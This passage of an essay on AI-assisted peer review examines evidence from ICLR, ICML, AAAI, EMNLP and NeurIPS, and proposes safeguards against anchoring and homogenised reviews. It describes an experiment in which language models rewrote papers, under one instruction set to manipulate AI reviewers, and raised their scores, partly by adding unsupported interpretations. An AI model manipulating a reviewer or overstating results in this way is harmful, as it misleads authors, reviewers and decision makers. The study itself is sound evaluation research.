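Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, tested this on more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text an LLM had written, and counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. The AI-assisted reviews would therefore include any that an LLM had written entirely.

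Their main analysis covers ICLR 2024 and 2025, where rejected papers are also public. The table shows how many more points, on a scale from 1 to 10, papers received from AI-assisted reviews than from other reviews.

| Comparison | Human-written papers | AI-assisted papers | Apparent favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averages | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Adjusted for subject area | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
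| Reviews of the same paper | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Accepted papers only, adjusted for area | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

About three quarters of the apparent favouritism in the first two rows disappears when we compare reviews of the same paper, which rules out differences between papers. The remaining 0.10 points could be chance (p = 0.058), and so could the 0.13 points among accepted papers.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the remainder to the papers' quality, which they judged from one human review set aside for this purpose. AI-assisted reviews scored weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviews did, but scored strong papers about the same. AI-assisted papers were also weaker on average, making up 6.2% of the lowest-rated papers and 2.2% of the highest-rated. They therefore benefited more from the leniency, which applied to all weak papers.

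A rough calculation supports this explanation. In the sample that Sharma and colleagues divided by quality, 52% of the AI-assisted papers were in the weakest group, compared with 28% of the others. If AI-assisted reviews added 0.45 points to weak papers and nothing to the rest, they would appear to favour AI-assisted papers by about 0.11 points just because a larger share of those papers were weak. This matches the favouritism that Sharma and colleagues found when they compared reviews of the same paper.

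Some doubt remains about middling papers. When Sharma and colleagues compared different papers of similar quality, they still found significant favouritism of about half a point for papers rated 5 or 6. The effect disappeared when they compared reviews of the same paper, but each of the two ratings had fewer than 70 AI-assisted papers. A single human review is also a noisy measure of quality, as the NeurIPS experiments showed.

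### A drift towards middling scores

Sharma and colleagues also found that AI-assisted reviews gave more intermediate scores and fewer harsh ones. For human-written papers, the standard deviation of the scores was 11% lower in AI-assisted reviews than in other reviews (1.55 versus 1.74). For AI-assisted papers, it was nearly the same in both types of review.

In the earlier invented example, a 9% fall in the spread of individual scores was enough to hide a large rise in agreement between reviewers. The ICLR figures make such a fall in the ICML trial more plausible, though cautious people may simply be more likely to use AI.

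Models reviewing on their own can be much worse at telling good papers from bad. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the newer GPT-5-mini also favoured the middle of the scale, but its scores depended heavily on its instructions. It gave an 8 to 50% of the ICLR papers when it had reference papers for comparison, but to only 7% when told to act as an exceptionally tough reviewer. AI-assisted reviewers at ICLR still distinguished good papers from bad, so they evidently did more than copy a score like GPT-4o's.

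Area chairs seem to have kept their own judgement too. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI use in 49% of the meta-reviews at ICLR 2025. At the same review scores, papers with AI-assisted meta-reviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. But when GPT-4o was given the reviews for a sample of papers and asked to decide, it accepted only 19%, whereas ICLR had accepted 47%. If area chairs had been adopting the model's decisions, their AI-assisted decisions should have been harsher. Perhaps they use AI more when they have already decided to accept, because summarising an acceptance is easier than justifying a rejection.

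Sharma and colleagues warned that ICML's policy of matching willing authors with reviewers who may use LLMs could let in more weak AI-assisted papers. In the later ICML trial, Kim and colleagues found almost the same acceptance rates under both policies. That makes a large overall effect unlikely, but they did not report results for AI-assisted papers separately.

### Rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer

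Baumann and colleagues tested more directly whether AI reviewers reward polish, by changing the text of papers but not the research. They gave a language model 60 papers from ICLR 2026, each with an AI review, and had it rewrite them without human supervision, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. AI reviewers then scored the new versions.

Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the ten-point scale after rewriting. The average covers 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). One set of instructions told the rewriter to try to manipulate the reviewer, which goes well beyond rewording, but the increase was significant in nearly every combination. Scores tended to rise more with the GPT reviewers than with Claude, possibly partly because the rewriters were also GPT models and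 wrote in a similar style.

Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini rarely criticised unclear writing. If these models are similar, a paper's wording can affect their scores even when their reviews rarely mention it. An author or area chair who read only the comments could not tell that the wording had affected the score.

When an AI rewrite makes a paper easier to understand, reviewers should sometimes judge it more favourably. Authors who write in a second language have the most to gain. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can improve a manuscript, but they object to rewriting that nobody checks, because authors remain responsible for whatever the model adds.

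The edits give some support to both sides. Many were stylistic, adding hedges such as "may" and "suggests" and emphatic words such as "robust". Some added interpretations that the experiments did not support, for which a careful reviewer should have lowered the score. Baumann and colleagues do not report whether human experts preferred the new versions, so it's unclear how much of the 0.45 points reflects better writing. Experts could settle this by rating both versions without knowing which was which.

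The rewritten papers were also more alike than the originals. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or 6.5%, on the same kind of scale that Baumann and colleagues used for reviews. Based on the reported effect size, a random pair of rewritten papers was more alike than a random pair of originals about 76% of the time.

The experiment shows only that wording became more uniform, though Baumann and colleagues describe this as a step towards an "intellectual monoculture". The papers still addressed 60 different problems. Some uniformity in presentation helps readers, which is why many medical journals require abstracts with fixed headings. Authors may change what they study, which would be more serious.

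### From the reviewer's tool to the author's choices

For a reviewing tool to change what researchers do, several things have to happen, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI reviewers stress some criteria more than experts do | Shown, but the criteria vary with the model |
| Reviewers with AI help come to stress the same criteria | Weak evidence from ICLR, with older reviews as the comparison |
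| Papers that meet those criteria gain acceptance more often | Not shown for assisted human reviewers |
| Authors find out what the tools reward | Easy, because they can run similar models themselves |
| Authors rewrite their papers to suit the tools | It would raise AI scores, but nobody has shown how many authors do it for this reason |
| Authors choose research that the tools reward | Conjecture |

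The third step is crucial because a higher AI score helps an author only if it influences a human decision. AAAI's AI reviews contained no scores, and ICML's permissive policy barred reviewers from asking an LLM for a verdict. Authors would have a much stronger incentive to seek a higher AI score at a venue that showed reviewers the score, or where reviewers privately asked a chatbot for one.

Authors can already ask a chatbot to review a draft, and some would probably assume that reviewers' tools have similar preferences. Heavy AI rewriting was still uncommon in the most recent ICLR papers that Sharma and colleagues examined. Their method flagged 3.3% of the papers, compared with 27% of the reviews, but it would miss authors who follow an AI's advice without using its words.

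Authors respond to what they think human reviewers want. Fourteen of the human–computer interaction researchers in *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) believed that papers about systems containing an LLM now had to include a technical evaluation as well as a study with users. Another described presenting a sophisticated interface and the difficulty of writing prompts as evidence of technical novelty. Authors would probably respond to an AI tool's criteria in the same way once they believed that the tool affected decisions.

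Authors already face pressure to please human reviewers, whose preferences also follow fashions. If journals shared the same AI tool, authors would find it harder to escape that pressure by submitting elsewhere.

### A theory paper with few experiments

Suppose a doctoral student proves that a popular family of training methods can never solve a certain kind of problem. The proof uses mathematics that few people in the field know, and the paper contains one small simulation. The conference gives its three reviewers a tool that always suggests requesting more baselines and ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes).

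The first reviewer follows the proof and ignores the tool's suggestion to ask for more experiments. The second cannot follow the proof and makes the request, glad to have something concrete to write. The third admires the result but adds the request because it sounds like something a thorough reviewer would ask. Two reviewers have therefore told the area chair that the experiments are inadequate, and only one has discussed the proof.

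Often all three reviewers will make the request. Suppose that, without the tool, each reviewer would ask for more experiments in 80% of papers that need them and 20% of those that don't. With the tool, these figures rise to 90% and 70%. If the reviewers decide independently, the chance that all three ask is:

| Paper | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Needs more experiments | 51% | 73% |
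| Does not need them | 0.8% | 34% |

Without the tool, three reviewers are 64 times as likely to all request more experiments when a paper needs them as when it does not. With the tool, they are only about twice as likely. An area chair who doesn't know this will give three reviews written with the tool far more weight than they deserve.

The student could spend a month running comparisons that have no bearing on the theorem, then move part of the proof to an appendix to make room for them. If the paper is rejected anyway, the student may choose a more conventional project next time, and the field could end up with less theory without any reviewer having decided that it should.

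The tool's request would be reasonable if the paper claimed that its result explains why real systems fail, because a proof alone cannot establish that. A different model that engages with mathematics as often as GPT-5 does could instead direct the reviewers to a doubtful lemma. It could also be too generous, since Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's scores exceeded human scores by more in theory than in most other areas. To judge the theorem itself, the area chair can ask what each request could reveal. Checking the proof could reveal a gap, which would mean that the student had not established the theorem, but running another baseline could not show that the theorem is false.

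## Ways to help reviewers without steering their verdicts

The conference in that example made the same suggestion to all three reviewers while they were still deciding what to write. It could have made the suggestion later, worded it differently or shown it to fewer reviewers. But with most of these changes, some reviewers would never use a correct criticism.

### Recording the reviewer's own view first

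A venue can hide the AI text until the reviewer has submitted a report. The Alignment journal, a planned journal for research on AI alignment, intends to do this to avoid anchoring. AAAI's instructions for 2026 had a similar effect, because reviewers in the second phase had to finish by 5 October and saw the AI review in the author response phase, which began two days later. Many of the AAAI respondents who said whether the AI review had changed their evaluation had therefore probably written that evaluation before they read the AI review.

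Reviewers who write their own assessment before seeing the AI's can weigh its reasons against their own. The venue also gets a record of their initial views, which it needs to measure anchoring.

In the best-known experiment on this idea, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people online which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either choose an answer first, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it. These obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy thinking hard.

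In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with advice from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, so writing first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

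Neither advice experiment involved a task as long or as open to argument as a review. Peer reviewers might hold on to a first view even more firmly, since they have spent hours on a paper and written out their reasons. But Liu and colleagues found that reviewers revised their scores after an undeniable correction.

The cost depends on how good the AI is. Suppose an AI review contains 19 correct criticisms and one false one, roughly the accuracy that King and Worthington found. The adoption rates here are invented:

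| | Correct criticisms adopted | False criticisms adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads the AI review first | 80% of 19 = 15.2 | 60% of 1 = 0.6 |
| Reviewer writes first | 50% of 19 = 9.5 | 20% of 1 = 0.2 |

On these numbers, the safeguard excludes about 14 correct criticisms for each false one. But the panel loses little if individual reviewers leave a correct criticism out of their reports, because it has to reach the decision only once and the area chair can read the AI review too.

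The Alignment journal notes that hiding its AI report could also waste time if the report raises a problem that reviewers would have wanted the authors to fix first. The journal plans to let reviewers use any chatbot they like, so hiding the report won't guarantee that they form their first opinion without AI.

### Scores, questions and checkable claims

The easiest precaution is to leave out the AI's score, as AAAI did. Area chairs lose little without the score. But the text can still imply a verdict. If it lists two strengths and fifteen weaknesses, a reviewer can guess what the model would recommend.

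A tool can also ask questions instead of stating conclusions, so that reviewers have to find the answers in the paper. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive topics were logically valid. People recognised flawed reasoning better when the AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it stated it directly. However, the AI was always right, so the result doesn't show whether questions protect people from bad advice.

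Whether a question steers reviewers depends largely on its wording. "Why did the authors leave out the obvious baseline?" assumes the paper has a flaw. "Which result would most change your mind if it failed to replicate?" lets reviewers choose the result and look for the problem themselves. But it takes longer to answer, and a reviewer in a hurry may just pass the question on to the authors, as one did with the ICLR agent's suggestions.

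Another option is to limit the AI to claims that a reviewer can check. The Alignment journal has a practical test for such claims in its plans for screening submissions: someone could quote a paragraph or two, explain what is wrong, and expect an editor to agree confidently. Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Responsibly Adopt LLMs in the Peer Review Process?*, propose three tasks of roughly this kind:

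- **Reproducing results.** Before reviewers receive the paper, AI agents run any code the authors submitted, write their own version from the paper's description, and compare the results with the published ones. Their report lists the choices they had to make because the paper left out details.
- **Checking references.** Agents open the cited works and check whether they support the paper's claims.
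- **Flagging ethical issues.** A model looks for matters that clear rules cover, such as sensitive data or missing information about human annotators.

Reviewers would still judge novelty and significance themselves. Agreement is harmless here if the claims are true, since three reviewers who know that the code doesn't run share a fact about the paper. The tools could also help reviewers find flaws they would otherwise miss. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could find some flaws of this kind.

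A checkable claim protects a reviewer only if the reviewer checks it. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, requires reviewers to verify any AI analysis they rely on, but a busy reviewer may not. A reproduction could also fail because the agent made an error. The separate questions about novelty and impact that Zhu and colleagues propose become more necessary when a tool comments only on checkable matters.

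### Different help for different reviewers

A venue could give the reviewers of one paper different prompts or models, hoping that the reviewers would then make different mistakes. In the earlier example, an AI tool cut the standard deviation of each reviewer's error from 1.0 to 0.8 but raised the error correlation to 0.6, so the mean squared error of a panel of four rose from 0.40 to 0.448. If a mixture of tools lowered the correlation to 0.45, the panel's error would fall to 0.376. But if weaker models in the mixture also raised the individual standard deviation to 0.9, the panel's error would be 0.476, higher than with a single tool.

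Mixing models may not lower the correlation by much, since using more diverse models was one of the six remedies that failed to fix Mueller's AI panels. It could also be unfair to authors whose reviewers received the harsher models.

Giving the tool to only some of the reviewers is simpler. Suppose that two assisted reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, and any other pair's a correlation of 0.2. The panel's error is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by 16. With two assisted reviewers it is

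$$\frac{2(0.64)+2(1)+2(0.384)+2(0.2)+8(0.16)}{16}\approx 0.358$$

The other cases work the same way:

| Assisted reviewers out of four | Panel's mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.363 |
| 2 | 0.358 |
| 3 | 0.387 |
| 4 | 0.448 |

With these invented numbers, helping half the panel works best, because it gains some of the tool's accuracy without copying its mistakes into every review. If assisted reviewers' errors correlated at only 0.3, helping all four reviewers would work best. No venue has measured these correlations, so nobody knows which case is more realistic.

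### Showing the AI review only to the area chair or the authors

If only the area chair sees the AI review, the reviewers stay independent of it and the panel still benefits from its findings. The medical journal NEJM AI tried something similar, according to the Alignment journal. Its editors asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to review clinical trial papers that several editors already expected to accept. The models found design flaws and statistical anomalies that some human reviewers had missed, and the editors questioned the models at length about the statistics.

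If only the area chair sees the AI review, any anchoring affects the person with the most influence over the decision. The area chair could limit this by drafting an assessment from the human reviews before opening the AI one. A venue that also wants the AI review to teach reviewers would have to release it to them later.

EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, announced in its *Call for Main Conference Papers* that authors could opt in to receive AI reviews in 2026 and comment on how useful they were. The reviews would "not inform any part of the conference decision process". To protect confidentiality, the organisers planned to run open-weight models on their own computers or use commercial models that retain no data. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes the accompanying anonymous survey on the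 reviews' usefulness and factual accuracy.

This separation is complete only if authors receive the AI review after their rebuttal, the reply they write to the human reviewers. If they had it earlier, they could use its arguments in the rebuttal or start fixing problems that no reviewer had raised. But sending it later means that a serious error the AI has found cannot affect the decision.

This also burdens authors less. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, is much less worried about AI reviews as optional second opinions than about reviews that authors must answer point by point. Li once saw an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper, and argues that no study has tested how such reviews affect a normal review cycle in which authors must reply. EMNLP's survey won't show this, and it can't show how AI affects reviewers either, because reviewers never see the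 AI reviews.

In 2025, Jaeho Kim and colleagues proposed another reason for conferences to send AI reviews to authors. Authors could compare them with the human reviews and flag any supposedly human review that looked machine-written, which might deter lazy reviewers. The Alignment journal is unconvinced because authors can easily get an AI review themselves, and it thinks editors are better placed to recognise careless use of AI.

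### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

NeurIPS is testing an LLM interface that it built into OpenReview, the website where its reviewers read papers and submit reports. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns a participating reviewer to one of three conditions: no AI help, open-ended conversation with minimal guidance, or conversation with more structured guidance. It does not give the probability of each assignment. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition the reviewer was in.

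NeurIPS logs everything reviewers type and all the model's output, along with the final review and survey responses, and replaces all identities with random strings. The principal investigator is Joydeep Biswas, the lead author of AAAI's report on its AI reviews. Reviewers submitted their reports in June, but NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results by early December.

The same person can review one paper with AI help and another without, so differences between keen and reluctant AI users need not distort the comparison, as they may have in the ICLR 2024 study. The logs are even more useful because researchers can check whether a criticism in the final review appeared first in the reviewer's own messages or in the model's answers.

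The design also has some weaknesses. The NeurIPS handbook described a plan to include every reviewer, but the experiment's page limits it to reviewers who consent and papers whose authors agree, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Reviewers in the assisted conditions don't have to use the LLM, and those without assistance might use a forbidden one, as many did at ICML. Reviewers may also apply what they learn from the structured guidance on one paper to a later, unassisted one, which would make the guidance look less effective than it is.

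NeurIPS also does not describe any control over when reviewers consult the LLM. It counts reviewers who read the paper before asking for help the same as those who open the chat first. The logs might be enough to separate the two groups, but reviewers choose the order themselves, so the comparison would not be randomised.

Testing for homogenisation also requires at least two reviewers of the same paper to have had the same help. If each of the three conditions is equally likely and a paper has four participating reviewers, the chance that at least two receive structured guidance is about 41%. With only two reviewers, it is one in nine. Assigning all of a paper's reviewers to one condition, as ICLR did for some papers in its feedback trial, would produce more pairs of reviewers who had the same help.

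### What structured guidance might do

Structured guidance could protect a reviewer's judgement or standardise it. The effect probably depends on whether the guidance structures the reviewer's procedure or the content of the review. NeurIPS has not published its guidance in detail.

Guidance on procedure might have reviewers write down the paper's main claim and their biggest doubt before they talk to the model, then find the passage relevant to each of the model's answers. Two reviewers could follow these steps and still worry about different things. Guidance on content might consist of questions for every reviewer about baselines, ablations, statistical tests and reproducibility. That would make it less likely that all the reviewers forget to check the statistics, but it might also lead them all to request experiments for a theory paper.

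Open-ended conversation with a model isn't necessarily safer than a human-written list. A reviewer who types "what are the weaknesses of this paper?" lets the model choose which weaknesses to raise, and other reviewers who ask the same question may get much the same answer. With a human-written list, the conference can at least see and change what it asks reviewers to look for.

Such a list could vary by contribution type, which NeurIPS already asks authors to choose and reviewers to consider when they interpret the criteria. Guidance for a theory paper could start with the proof. A conference could also require all reviewers to check a few basic points and give each reviewer one additional area to examine, though a reviewer assigned to the experiments might then neglect a doubt about the theory.

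### What trials should measure besides quality

Area chairs' ratings can show that individual reviews improved even if the panel as a whole got worse. To detect that decline, researchers would need to compare the reviews of each paper with one another.

The similarity measure that Baumann and colleagues used would be an easy start, but a better method would be to break each review into separate criticisms and have experts match the ones that two reviewers share. The experts should also judge whether the shared criticisms are correct and important, because overlap will also increase if a tool helps every reviewer find a paper's fatal flaw.

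To measure error correlation, researchers could give reviewers mock papers with planted errors and record what each person misses. If each of two reviewers misses a share $m$ of the errors, and both miss a share $m_{12}$, the correlation between their misses is

$$r=\frac{m_{12}-m^2}{m(1-m)}$$

Suppose two reviewers each miss 70% of the errors. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 49% of the errors. If they both miss 60%, the correlation between their misses is $(0.60-0.49)/0.21$, or about 0.52. Some errors are hard for everyone to find, which raises the correlation even without AI, so the useful figure is the difference in correlation between assisted and unassisted pairs.

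Unconventional papers need a separate comparison because they are too few to affect the overall averages much. The contribution types at NeurIPS include "Concept & Feasibility", for risky ideas with preliminary results, and "Negative Results". Researchers could test whether AI help changes the scores of these papers more than those of ordinary ones. NeurIPS already warns area chairs in its handbook that reviewers often treat unfashionable subjects unfairly and that new approaches can't initially match the best existing results. A tool could increase this unfairness if it prompted reviewers to expect competitive results from every paper, or reduce it by reminding them of the handbook's advice.

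The handbook also warns reviewers that some authors may have adjusted their text to suit an LLM, and asks them not to penalise authors who wrote for people. A trial could test whether assisted reviewers follow that advice by including an original and an AI-polished version of the same paper.

### Whether reviewers learn or lose skill

Some AAAI respondents feared that heavy reliance on AI would erode reviewing skill. Choi and colleagues point out that conferences increasingly depend on junior researchers, and that submissions are growing faster than these reviewers gain experience. Juniors who let a model find the problems may never learn to find them themselves, but comparing their own work with a good model's could give them the prompt feedback that Houry and colleagues thought reviewers needed. Kim and colleagues cite research from other fields supporting both possibilities and consider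 the effects in peer review poorly understood.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The result may also not carry over to peer review, because spotting a growth on a screen depends on constant visual attention, whereas a reviewer has time to reread a paragraph.

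An experiment with novices suggests that the form of the help matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students maths practice with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that offered teacher-designed hints, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower than the group without AI on a later exam that everyone took without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm, but its users did no better on the exam than the group without AI.

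The students' practice scores would have been a misleading measure of what they had learned. Area chairs' ratings of AI-assisted reviews have the same limitation. To measure skill, a conference would have to ask reviewers to assess a paper without help at a later date. Six months would be a sensible minimum wait, because the benefit of the BMJ's training was undetectable by then.

Such a trial could randomly assign new reviewers to work without AI, to read an AI review before writing their own, or to write their own first and then compare it with the AI's. The third group seems the most likely to improve, because it would get practice as well as feedback. It would also do the most work, and a conference might struggle to persuade unpaid reviewers to do it.
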